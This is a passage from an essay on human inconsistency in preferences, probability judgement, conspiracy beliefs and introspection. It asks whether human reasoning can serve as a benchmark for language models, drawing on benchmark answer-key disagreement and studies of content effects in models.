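P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z)

greater than 1. In this example it is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 sets of choices that groups of people made in earlier experiments. Only 12 broke the limit, four of them by a statistically significant margin. At the 5% level they used, chance alone could produce about five significant results. They also point out that Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's original data in 1985 with the correct statistics and found only one significant violation of his own criterion.

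Passing the test doesn't prove that preferences are consistent. Suppose Maria had circular preferences but made the opposite choice by mistake a third of the time. The three terms would be 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is within the limit. As *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) describes it, the method also assumes that a person samples at random from a mixture of preferences on each choice. If a mood lasts for an hour, successive choices are not independent, and the usual calculations of what could happen by chance no longer apply.

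*Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed Tversky's results and those of six later versions of his experiment. The researchers kept his majority criterion, although they knew that Regenwetter and colleagues reject it, and found that many individuals violated it. Their model, in which people weigh the difference in prize against the difference in chance, fitted most individuals' choices very well and predicted many of the violations. Moods could produce circular preferences in either direction, so a predictable pattern is some evidence that people were following a rule like the one Tversky suspected.

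Other circular preferences may even be reasonable. One example uses three dice, each with three numbers that appear twice. The first die has 2, 4 and 9, the second has 1, 6 and 8, and the third has 3, 5 and 7. On average, the first beats the second in five rolls out of nine, and the second beats the third and the third beats the first just as often. Someone who always picks the die more likely to win will therefore choose in a circle. According to *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, Butler and Pogrebna studied choices based on a paradox of this kind and concluded that the circles reflected real preferences, not random errors.

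Circular preferences seem to be uncommon when nobody is trying to produce them. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) describes them as relatively scarce, citing Regenwetter and colleagues, but recommends that researchers check for them before combining pairwise choices into a ranking. People do, however, commonly choose differently when offered the same two options again.

### Linda and the noise in memory

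In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman introduced the best-known example of probabilistic incoherence. Participants read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice as a student. They then ranked statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first. In some versions, more than 80% of participants ranked it higher anyway. Psychologists call this the *conjunction fallacy*.

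Tversky and Kahneman attributed the fallacy to people judging by resemblance. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a typical bank teller. But Costello and Watts (2012) point out in *Surprisingly Rational* that people also commit the fallacy when they have no stereotype to rely on, such as when the question is about imaginary aliens. They propose that people estimate probabilities correctly apart from random errors in memory.

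Suppose Ben wants to know how often it is both cloudy and cold. He thinks back over 100 days, of which 30 were both, but he misremembers one day in ten. He will miss about 3 of the 30 days and wrongly count about 7 of the other 70, so his estimate will be 34% on average. If 80 of the days were cloudy, cold or both, he will miss about 8 and wrongly count about 2, which gives 74%. Random errors pull low estimates up and high estimates down because the larger group of days produces more errors. If the true probability is P and the chance of misremembering a day is d, the average estimate is (1 − 2d)P + d.

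This explains why people overestimate the probability of rare events and underestimate that of common ones. It also explains why they often give the parts of an event a higher total probability than the whole, as Ben did with his two football teams. If each team really won the league a quarter of the time and Ben misremembered one season in ten, his average estimates would be 30% for each team and 50% for either of them, the same estimates that cost him €0.10. For an event and its opposite, however, the errors balance, and the estimates should add up to 100% on average. The total of 118% that Imel and Qi found for Qwen3-4B must therefore have another cause.

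Costello and Watts tested their theory with a sum in which the errors should cancel. For any events A and B, probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Adding the cloudy days to the cold days counts the days that were both twice. Subtracting those days once leaves the days that were cloudy or cold, and subtracting these leaves nothing. Here is the sum for Ben:

| | True percentage of days | Ben's average estimate |
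|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | 70% | 66% |
| Cold | 40% | 42% |
| Cloudy and cold | 30% | 34% |
| Cloudy or cold | 80% | 74% |

All four estimates are wrong, but 66 + 42 − 34 − 74 is still 0. Each estimate contains the same added d, and the sum adds two estimates and subtracts two, so the d's cancel. This leaves (1 − 2d) times the true sum, which is zero.

In the first experiment, 83 people estimated how often different kinds of weather occur in Ireland, on a scale from 0 to 100. They committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases, and in 51% they rated "A or B" as less likely than A or B alone. Yet the four-term sum, which should equal zero, averaged only 0.66. In a second experiment with 66 people, it averaged −3.90. This is still small, but further from zero than chance would normally produce if all 594 values were independent. They weren't fully independent, since each person supplied nine.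 A second sum that should also equal zero averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts reported a combined average of −0.01 for the two sums, but that figure is less impressive than it looks because the two deviations have opposite signs and nearly cancel.

They also argue that no rule of thumb could explain these results unless its errors happened to cancel precisely. This goes too far, because the errors of one simple rule do cancel precisely. Suppose Ben ignores probability theory and takes a weighted average of his estimates, 70% for cloudy and 40% for cold. He gives the lower number two-thirds of the weight for "cloudy and cold", which makes 50%, and the higher number two-thirds of the weight for "cloudy or cold", which makes 60%. The sum is again 70 + 40 − 50 − 60 = 0. Nilsson, Juslin and colleagues have proposed a rule of this type, with some random variation added.

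The two theories make different predictions about people with unreliable memories. The averaging theory predicts that noisier people commit the fallacy less, because random variation should sometimes prevent it. Costello and Watts's theory predicts that they commit it more, because the fallacy occurs when random variation makes the estimate for "A and B" higher than the estimate for A. In their second experiment, noisier participants did commit it more (r = 0.57, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). However, Costello and Watts measured noise using other sums of the participants' estimates, and most of these sums added the estimate for "A and B" rather than subtracting it. Anyone who overestimated "A and B" for any reason would therefore appear noisier and also commit the fallacy more often, so part of the correlation results from how noise was measured.

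Noise alone can't explain the Linda result either. Even if A and "A and B" were equally probable, random errors would make people rate "A and B" higher at most half the time, well short of the 80% in the original experiment. Costello and Watts think features of that experiment inflated the figure. The rate fell to between 10% and 50% when researchers replaced talk of probability with bets or made the meaning of "and" unmistakable, and to between 20% and 40% when they asked how many in a group of women like Linda were bank tellers. Researchers also dispute whether people who fail the original version are irrational or are answering a badly designed question.

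Random errors remain a good explanation for many of the smaller mistakes. But only the averages are nearly coherent. The individual sums in the first experiment had a standard deviation of 27 points, so one person's answers about one pair of events were often far from coherent.

### Could all of these be true?

A person may contradict herself because she fails to notice the contradiction. In *Illusions in Reasoning about Consistency* (2000), Philip Johnson-Laird and colleagues asked people directly whether sets of statements could all be true. They found that people make predictable mistakes. Here is a puzzle similar to theirs. Only one of these two statements about a museum is true:

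1. It has a café or a shop, or both.
2. It has a shop and a garden.

The museum can't have both a shop and a garden, because that would make both statements true, and only one of them is. Most of us are tempted to say it can, since the second statement describes exactly that.

Johnson-Laird and colleagues think that people imagine what the world would be like if a statement were true, but neglect what it would be like if the statement were false. In the puzzle, people picture the second statement as true and forget that the first must then be false, so there would be no café and no shop. The shortcut saves memory and usually works. It can also produce the opposite mistake, where people think statements conflict when they could all be true.

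These puzzles are artificial. People seldom say that exactly one of two overlapping statements is true, and some participants may have taken the phrase less strictly than the experimenters intended. The results show where people fail to detect contradictions, but not how often they overlook them in ordinary life. Maria's three statements about the museum aren't misleading in this way, and most people would notice the contradiction at once if they heard them together.

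### Dead and alive

Even beliefs that obviously contradict each other can be positively correlated. In *Dead and Alive*, Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012) asked 137 students about conspiracy theories surrounding the death of Princess Diana. The more students believed that she had faked her own death, the more they tended to believe that someone had murdered her. In a second study, they asked 102 students about the American raid in which Osama bin Laden was killed. The more students believed that he was already dead before the raid, the more they tended to believe that he was still alive. To explain this, the researchers proposed that both theories in each pair fit a broader belief that the authorities are hiding something.

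Almost none of the students in the study believed that Diana had faked her death, although the study became well known as evidence that conspiracy theorists believe contradictions. Wood and colleagues report that the average agreement with that claim was 1.52 on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement with it was also fairly weakly correlated with agreement that business enemies killed her (0.25) and that rogue members of the secret service did (0.15, not statistically significant).

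van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, noticed that people who reject both theories can produce the correlation by themselves. Someone who thinks Diana died in a car accident will strongly disagree that she was murdered and strongly disagree that she faked her death. If a study includes many people like this and a few who are less certain about everything, answers to the two questions will rise and fall together even if nobody believes both theories.

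Four studies with 7,641 adults in total tested this by also asking whether participants believed the official story. Among those who did, the correlation between beliefs in rival conspiracy theories averaged 0.43. Among those who rejected the official story, it was slightly negative (−0.13), and when one theory implied that a person was dead and the other that the person was alive, it was −0.25. One exception was in the Dutch study, where people who rejected the scientific account of climate change were more likely to believe that the climate isn't changing if they also believed that it is changing without human influence. But the studies found no support for the original claim that believing Diana was murdered makes people more likely to think she is alive.

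The dispute resumed in August 2026, when Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026), in *Still very much dead and alive*, argued that correlations are the wrong way to measure inconsistency. Suppose three people give the following probabilities for the two theories about Diana:

| | She was murdered | She faked her death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90% | 40% | 130% |
| Second person | 70% | 60% | 130% |
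| Third person | 50% | 80% | 130% |

Among these three people, belief in one theory has a perfect negative correlation with belief in the other. All three are still incoherent, because the theories can't both be true and each person gives them probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

Miani and colleagues converted agreement ratings from eight earlier studies with 8,590 participants, including those of van Prooijen and colleagues, into probabilities. They then checked whether people's probabilities for two incompatible theories added up to more than 100%, which would be incoherent. Of those who scored high on belief in conspiracies, 58% exceeded 100% on at least one pair, compared with 11% of those who scored low. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of incoherence was 91% for the strongest believers and 3% for the weakest. Random answering doesn't explain this, because incoherent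 pairs were more common than they would be if people had answered each question independently.

Converting ratings to percentages makes a large difference, though. On a five-point scale, "strongly disagree" becomes 0%, the midpoint 50%, and "agree" 75%. A person who agrees that Diana was murdered and ticks the midpoint for the other theory therefore gets a total of 125%, even if she ticked the midpoint only because she had no opinion. Van Prooijen and colleagues, by contrast, found that fewer than 3% of participants on average endorsed both theories in a pair. The test is also asymmetric, as Miani and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who rejects every theory can never exceed 100%, so the test can only detect inconsistency in people who believe at least one theory.

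They addressed both problems in a new experiment with 469 Americans, who read invented stories and gave probabilities directly. In one story, a politician's eight-year-old daughter disappears from a ski school for three days. Some participants then saw two statements together, one saying that her father had secretly held her to misuse public funds and the other saying that this was false. The two probabilities should add up to exactly 100%, so participants could now be incoherent by rejecting both statements as well as by accepting both. Other participants saw two rival conspiracy explanations, or explanations that involved only accidents.

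People who believed more in conspiracies were again more likely to be incoherent, even about accidents and even when one statement simply denied the other. In those two cases their incoherence was no larger than other people's, but it was larger for explanations that involved conspiracies. Miani and colleagues attribute these results to a general tendency to monitor logic less closely and a willingness to accept whatever fits a conspiratorial view of the world. The test with a statement and its denial is strict, since someone who answers 60% and 45% already counts as incoherent, and ordinary noise would often put the total off by 5 points.

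The two teams agree more than their titles suggest. Few people flatly believe that Diana is both dead and alive, but many who distrust the official story give too much credence to several alternatives at once. Interviews from a Serbian study, *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?*, give some idea of how people manage this. According to Miani and colleagues, the interviewees treated the theories as more or less likely possibilities and often focused on what they had in common, such as distrust of the authorities, while playing down conflicting details.

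### Keeping one's word

Outside the laboratory, other people help us stay consistent. A friend can remember what someone said an hour ago and remind them of it. Most experiments on stability deliberately remove this help by disguising the repeated cases or mixing in others, so they may underestimate how consistent people are around other people.

The psychologist Nick Chater argues in *The Mind Is Flat* that people have no stable beliefs stored in the depths of their minds and improvise their answers as they go along. Stafford, in *Barnacle Geese, Bright Lines and The Regulation of Beliefs*, accepts much of this but thinks that it leaves out a source of stability, which he calls "consistency-from-without". People try to agree with what they have already said in public. Once Maria has told her friend that she prefers the museum to the beach, she has a reason to keep choosing it, even if she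 made up the preference on the spot. (Experiments on "choice blindness", in which people defend choices they never made, suggest that this can go surprisingly far.)

One objection is that people can make almost any behaviour look consistent by inventing a suitable rule. Stafford imagines someone who brings home three apples and keeps two because he did the shopping. The next day his partner brings home three pears, and he again keeps two, this time because he cleaned the house. He can claim he was always following the rule that whoever worked harder gets the bigger share. Stafford answers that other people limit such excuses. They have to keep track of the rules too, so they prefer simple ones and become suspicious when the exceptions multiply.

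His main example is the barnacle goose, which some medieval Christians classified as a fish. This allowed them to eat it during Lent, when the Church prohibited meat. Instead of breaking the rule, they reclassified one species and kept the rule for every other bird. In 1215 the Pope condemned the practice and affirmed that the geese were birds, but many people in Ireland ignored the ruling.

The argument that public commitments keep people consistent is plausible, but it needs better evidence. If it is right, inconsistency should damage a speaker's reputation. Stafford looked for experiments that tested this directly and found few, if any. He also notes that some wildly inconsistent politicians seem to thrive.

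## Can human reasoning serve as the benchmark for machines?

Suppose the Maritime Museum replaces the clerk at its information desk with a chatbot, which tells some visitors that the museum closes on Mondays and others that it opens every day. The director defends the chatbot by saying that people contradict themselves too. They do, but the strength of her defence depends on whether she is comparing the chatbot with an average person, an experienced clerk, a team of clerks who correct each other, or an imaginary clerk who never makes a mistake.

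### Four possible benchmarks

To use the average person as a benchmark, researchers have to give a sample of people the same questions they give the machine. Many tests of language models, including Gu and Chen's, leave this step out. The resulting benchmark depends on who is in the sample and how hard they try.

Experts set a higher standard, but often only in their own field. In the *Wason selection task*, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on its back. The right choices are the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people pick the D, but many also pick the 3, even though nothing on its back could break the rule. According to Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects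 on reasoning tasks*, even academic mathematicians got abstract versions of this puzzle right less than half the time.

Communities often do better than their members. Mathematicians find errors in each other's proofs, and a second fingerprint examiner can catch most of the matches that the first wrongly ruled out. If the museum compared its chatbot with a team of clerks, a fair test would give the team time to confer and give the chatbot whatever checks the museum would use in practice, such as a second program that compares its answers with the official opening hours.

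An ideal reasoner never contradicts itself, has coherent degrees of belief and sees every consequence of what it believes. Nobody has reasoned like this, so the ideal is a norm rather than a benchmark. The director can use it to recognize that the chatbot has made a mistake, but not to decide how many mistakes to accept.

### Are human errors only slips?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen thought the norm for reasoning could not be so far removed from real people. He argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that no experiment could show people to be irrational. His argument treats this norm like the rules of grammar. Linguists work out the rules of English from what native speakers find acceptable, so they can hardly conclude that native speakers have the rules wrong. Speakers do lose track of long sentences, but these are errors of performance that leave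 their underlying competence intact.

Cohen held that the rules of reasoning rest on people's intuitions about which inferences are acceptable, so people can go wrong only by breaking those rules accidentally. If most participants in an experiment give an answer the experimenter counts as wrong, either they slipped or the experimenter applied the wrong standard. On this view, human competence is the standard for reasoning, and a machine could reason better than people only by making fewer accidental errors.

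One reply, from the philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett, is to rely on the considered judgement of experts, in which case most people could be wrong about a rule. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested whether errors are just slips. If errors were only momentary lapses, someone who made one on a logic puzzle should be no more likely than anyone else to make one on a statistics problem. Stanovich and West gave about 700 students a range of reasoning tasks. In one, the students had to decide how much weight to give a friend's emotional story about a car when a large survey of owners pointed the other way. Students who did badly on one task tended to do badly on others, with correlations mostly between 0.25 and 0.40. A combined score on seven tasks correlated at 0.55 with results on the SAT, an American university admissions test.

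These correlations are hard to explain if all errors are random slips. But some errors fit Cohen's description. For example, fingerprint examiners who wrongly ruled out a match usually didn't do so again.

Stanovich and West also used differences between people to test the norms themselves. If people who think harder about a problem move towards the textbook answer, that is some evidence that the answer is right. The method can also provide evidence against a norm. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed participants arguments for and against a principle of decision theory that says people should ignore any outcome that will be the same whichever option they choose. Participants found the arguments against it at least as convincing, and most of those who had violated the principle continued to do so.

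This test is reasonable but not decisive, because students with high SAT scores may be better at guessing which answer an examiner wants. Intelligence also doesn't protect people from most of these errors. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts the correlation between intelligence and performance on many probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks at 0.20 to 0.35. Even the higher figure accounts for only about 12% of the differences in people's performance. A panel of clever people would therefore not be a safe substitute for the ideal reasoner.

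### Norms that ignore the question

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer developed the other half of Cohen's defence, that experimenters often apply the wrong standard, though he distanced himself from Cohen's reliance on the intuitions of untrained people. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), he criticises such standards as "content-blind" because psychologists choose a rule from logic or statistics, invent a story to go with it, and then mark the answers as if the story made no difference.

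His main example is Linda, whom most participants considered more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This answer breaks the conjunction rule only if participants read the question as the experimenters meant it. Depending on the study, about 20% to 50% of participants took "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not active in the feminist movement. On that reading, neither option includes the other, so it is not a mistake to think the feminist bank teller is more likely. "Probable" can also mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and Linda's description makes the feminist bank teller more plausible.

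Gigerenzer also doubts that the laws of probability apply to single events, since some statisticians use them only for repeatable events. This objection is weaker, because a bookmaker could still use Ben's incoherent forecast of next Monday's weather to take €0.20 from him, even though that Monday will happen only once.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, answered that people also make large, systematic errors when they estimate frequencies, where the laws of probability undoubtedly apply. Gigerenzer replied that he had never denied this and had tried to explain when such errors occur. Stanovich and West objected more generally that critics question a norm when most people violate it but never when most people comply. If ambiguous questions can make people look irrational, they should sometimes make people look rational by accident too.

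Researchers who test machines should take Gigerenzer's objection seriously. A chatbot that gives an unexpected answer may have reasoned badly, or it may have understood the question differently from the person who wrote the answer key.

### When people disagree with the answer key

Many tests of language models use answer keys that record human judgements. In 2024 Kejriwal and colleagues examined how reliable those judgements are by using a noise audit, the method Kahneman and his co-authors had used on insurance underwriters. They asked five people whether each of 2,000 short sentences from a test of common sense was plausible. All five agreed on 1,249 sentences, one person dissented on 497, and the vote was three to two on the remaining 254. People disagreed about "a dog plays volleyball", for example, but the official answer key gave a single correct answer to every item.

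They then tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each group and marked its answers twice, once against the majority vote and once against the official key:

| Human judgements | ChatGPT's score against the majority | ChatGPT's score against the official key |
|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 95% | 95% |
| One dissented | 90% | 86% |
| Three against two | 70% | 76% |

The choice of key changed the score by four points in the second group and by six in the opposite direction in the third. If we weight the groups by their size, the overall score is between 90% and 91% with either key, because the differences nearly cancel. The total can thus stay stable even when the keys disagree about many individual answers. When Kejriwal and colleagues marked individual people against the majority of the others, most scored somewhat above 90%. On some tests of this kind, less than one percentage point separates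 several of the leading models, which is too small a gap to mean much if the answer key is this uncertain.

Like the insurance audit, this study measured disagreement between people, not how stable each person's answers were. It also can't establish which side was right about the dog. But Kejriwal and colleagues' results do show that "human-level" can't mean always agreeing with the answer key, since people don't always agree with it.

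Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, found more disagreement in tests of social, moral and imaginative reasoning. They took 30 questions from each of ten tests and asked 240 people to rate the possible answers on a sliding scale. On average, 64% of participants agreed with the official answer, and for 80 of the 300 questions fewer than half did. A model that gave every official answer would therefore have been a poor imitation of these people. For example, the official answer classified "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but most participants thought it was supportive.

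Part of the disagreement may come from the sliding scale, since the original tests required a definite choice. More than half of the ratings were between 20 and 80, so people were often unsure. Many questions were also about irony, dark humour or morality, and may have no single right answer. The results are a good reason to distrust these answer keys, but not to doubt that Maria's three statements about the museum contradict each other.

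Ying and colleagues recommend comparing models with the full range of human answers, because an average may not match what anyone thinks. People saw different colours in the photograph known as "The Dress", and each felt sure of their own answer, but averaging their answers would suggest that everyone was undecided. Ying and colleagues also want test designers to publish human answers alongside corrected ones, because some uses of AI call for human errors and others don't. A museum simulating how visitors find their way around a new building would need a model that sometimes gets lost, but the chatbot on its information desk should give correct directions.

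### Coffee, stew and the stove

Lampinen and colleagues found that language models share some well-known human errors. If all students read, and some people who read also write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the essay writers may all be non-students. People still tend to accept this argument because its conclusion is believable, and they are much less likely to accept an argument with the same structure that concludes that some students are professors. The models showed a similar bias. The card puzzle also became easier for people, and clearly easier for most of the models, when it was about a realistic rule. If drinkers must be 21 or older, it is fairly obvious that we should check the person with the beer and the 16-year-old. Psychologists call these *content effects*, because the subject matter changes the answer when only the logic should.

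Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, looked for content effects in reasoning about everyday situations, using 142 people and 46 language models, 42 of them with openly available weights. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% on average, and people got 71% right. In one question, participants had to say whether coffee standing on a table gets warmer or colder when Ali turns on the stove. It gets colder, since it isn't on the stove, and 79% of participants answered correctly. When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% said it would get colder.

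Gigerenzer's objection applies here. People heat stew on a stove, so readers may reasonably assume that Ali is about to move the pot. Otherwise there would be little point in mentioning the stove. Errors on other questions are harder to excuse in this way. If a painting is north of Ali and he turns around, it is still north of him. People answered such questions correctly 58% of the time for nearby objects and 64% for distant ones such as cities.

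These errors weren't just lapses of attention. When a second group of participants again saw questions they had got wrong, their accuracy in the two rounds correlated at 0.60, and some of them defended their wrong answers in writing. Like Stanovich and West's results, this counts against Cohen's view that errors in reasoning are only slips.

Many of the questions that were hard for people were also hard for the models. Across question types, the accuracy of Gemma-4-12b, a small model from Google, had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy. To find out why, Studdiford and Lupyan identified which of the model's internal components responded to subject matter, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain, and which responded to relations such as "north of". Switching off the subject-matter components made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation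 components made less difference than switching off components at random. They conclude that both people and models rely heavily on matching patterns in everyday reasoning, but they have direct evidence of this only for the models, because the same experiment can't be done on human brains.

A model that answers like people is also not necessarily good at the task. Gemma-4-12b best predicted human answers but got only 61% of the questions right. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% and GPT-5.2 got 87%, and they resembled people less because they avoided many of the mistakes people made. Training models to match the average participant on these questions would make the most accurate ones less accurate.

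### Shame and shave

A model can also be too stable. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, asked 374 Americans and four language models to rate the morality of 30 actions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Half the people rated the original descriptions, and half rated versions with a few words changed. On average, people's ratings shifted by 2.20 points between the two versions, while the ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, shifted by only 0.42.

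That might look like a victory for the machine, but the researchers had deliberately changed the meaning. In one case, a man who cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". Here are the average ratings for three of the pairs:

| Original and changed wording | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / +0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
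| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 / −1.35 | +3.86 / +3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / +1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |

GPT-4o-mini's ratings for the shave and the prisoners barely changed when the meaning did, which is a fault. The odd wording is unlikely to explain this, because the instructions told both people and models that strange descriptions were not errors. The other three models changed their ratings more, by 0.75 to 1.25 points on average, but still much less than people did. One of them was Centaur, a model trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

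GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.99 with people's on the original descriptions, but only 0.53 on the changed ones. Anyone who had tested only the originals would have concluded that the model judged these actions almost exactly as people do. All four models are old by now, so these figures are weak evidence about the best current ones, but the design of the test is still useful. A good test of stability should include some changes that ought to alter the answer as well as some that ought not to, because a program that answers "yes" to everything would pass a test with only the second kind.

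### "People are inconsistent too"

Irrelevant details change people's answers as well as language models' answers. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that if this showed that models don't really reason, as critics often argue, it would show the same about people. Anyone who wants to deny that models reason needs evidence of something that people do and models don't.

Comparison with human error can also be a good defence of a decision to replace a person. Suppose a museum's former clerk gave the wrong opening hours to 4% of visitors and its chatbot gives them to 2%. The chatbot is inconsistent, but the museum would misinform twice as many visitors by bringing back the clerk. However, the director would need to have measured both error rates and taken into account how serious the mistakes were. A clerk who is wrong by ten minutes does less harm than a chatbot that sends a family to a closed museum.

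A chatbot's contradictions are still errors even if a human clerk would make them too. If it tells one visitor that the museum is open on Monday and another that it is closed, one of them has received a wrong answer. The comparison with a clerk also doesn't justify using the chatbot if the museum has a better option than either, such as a sign with the opening hours, which costs very little and gives every visitor the same information. For the same reason, nobody would accept a calculator that made as many mistakes as the average person, or a proof checker that overlooked as many gaps as a tired mathematician.

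Two reasoners with the same error rate can do different amounts of damage. If a museum's chatbot gets the holiday opening hours wrong, it may give the same wrong answer to thousands of people before anyone notices. When a museum has several clerks, no one person answers every visitor. People share many errors too, but clerks differ, so a visitor who doubts one can ask another. Asking a second chatbot may help less, because Studdiford and Lupyan found that many of the same questions misled models from different developers.

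## Do people have direct access to truth?

When Maria wants to know whether the Maritime Museum is open, she can walk there and try the door. If people could settle every question this easily, consistency wouldn't matter much. They would find their mistakes by checking the facts, and a contradiction between two beliefs would only tell them that they needed to check.

*Direct access* to a truth means knowing that something is so without relying on other beliefs or on a process that could mislead. If Maria infers that the museum is closed because its car park is empty, she relies on her belief about the car park. She may identify a friend by his voice on the phone without inferring anything, but she could still be wrong, because his brother sounds just like him. Philosophers have claimed that people have direct access to truths about the objects they perceive, their own minds and mathematics.

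### Seeing the door

People seem to see a door without having to infer that it is there, but what they see depends on processes they can't observe. For example, they judge depth partly from the way parallel lines converge. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, remark that it would be absurd to ask someone how much she had relied on this cue. A painter can use the same cue to make a flat wall look like a long corridor, and someone who mistakes it for a real one might walk towards it.

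The *argument from illusion* concludes that people never see ordinary objects directly. Suppose a white wall looks yellow to Maria because of the lighting:

1. The wall looks yellow to her, but it is white.
2. Whenever something looks yellow to a person, she is directly aware of something that really is yellow.
3. The wall isn't yellow, so she is directly aware of something else, perhaps an image in her mind.
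4. Seeing a white wall in daylight is the same kind of experience, so she isn't directly aware of the wall then either.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005), the second step is the most controversial. The philosopher C. D. Broad defended it by asking why a penny seen from an angle should look elliptical, rather than some other shape, if nothing elliptical is before the mind. One answer is that experience can misrepresent things, just as a map can show a bridge that exists nowhere. French and Walters found a gap in the third step, since even if Maria is aware of something yellow, she might also be directly aware of the white wall.

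Hallucinations are harder to explain because there is no object to be aware of. Someone could, in principle, hallucinate a churchyard and be unable to tell the experience from seeing a real one. If the two experiences are of the same kind, then seeing a churchyard can't consist in being in contact with it. Some direct realists, called *disjunctivists*, deny that the experiences are of the same kind. They say the churchyard is part of the experience of someone who sees it, and that someone hallucinating has a different experience, even if she can't tell the difference.

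John McDowell uses this idea to argue that a person who sees the churchyard has better grounds for believing in it than a person who hallucinates it. Crispin Wright objects that this doesn't answer a sceptic, who can grant that Maria may be in direct contact with the churchyard and still ask what entitles her to think so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) reports McDowell's reply that he never promised a proof and wanted only to remove the assumption that seeing gives no better grounds than hallucinating.

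Seeing a door directly wouldn't give Maria direct access to the truth about it. Direct realists may well be right that people see objects themselves, and the processing in Maria's eyes and brain could be how she sees the door. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* (2016) points out that seeing a table and hallucinating one could be completely different states and still support only the belief "I'm either seeing or hallucinating a table". Maria can look again in better light or touch the wall, but then she is checking one perception against another.

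### Reporting on one's own mind

Maria may be wrong about the wall, but it seems much harder for her to be wrong about why she likes it. *Introspection* is supposed to give people a way of learning about their own minds that outside observers don't have.

Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly all of them denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer suggested it.

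In another experiment, 152 students read an extract from a novel, some with a description of a baby's messy crib and some without it. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the extract. Yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the emotional impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their reactions by judging what would plausibly cause them, as an outside observer would. Their explanations can be correct, but on this view they don't come from observing the cause.

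These experiments don't show how often people are wrong in general, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations where they expected mistakes. They also accept that people have direct access to much private knowledge, such as what they are paying attention to and what they currently feel. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study doesn't test introspection of decisions, because it asks what caused a decision, not how the person decided. A shopper might know that she compared the fabrics and settled on the last pair, without knowing that its position had influenced her.

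People can also be wrong about which choice they made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Two participants saw how the trick worked, which left 354 switches for the analysis. The others noticed 46 of these (13%) at once, and no more than 26% when their comments in later interviews were counted. The faces weren't lookalikes, and participants noticed no more of the switches when the two faces were less similar.

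Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*. Participants were as confident and detailed when explaining choices they hadn't made as when explaining choices they had. Some of their reasons applied only to the wrong face, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Other reasons fitted only the original face, so some memory of the real choice had survived. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had switched the photographs.

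The researchers accept that most participants would have spotted the switches immediately if told to look for them. Little depended on the choice, and people may remember important decisions better. But the experiment shows that a sincere and detailed explanation is poor evidence that someone knows her own reasons. The reasons participants gave were often consistent with the photograph they were holding, which may be why so few noticed the switch.

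These mistakes concern causes and past choices, so someone could still have direct access to her current experience. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, doubts even this. In one of his examples, people keep their eyes fixed straight ahead while slowly moving an unseen playing card, held at arm's length, from one side towards the centre. Most are surprised by how close to the centre it must be before they can tell a jack from a queen. Sharp vision covers only one or two degrees, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length, but most people Schwitzgebel asks say they see a much wider area clearly at any moment. He suspects that they look straight at each part when they wonder whether it is clear, and so always find that it is.

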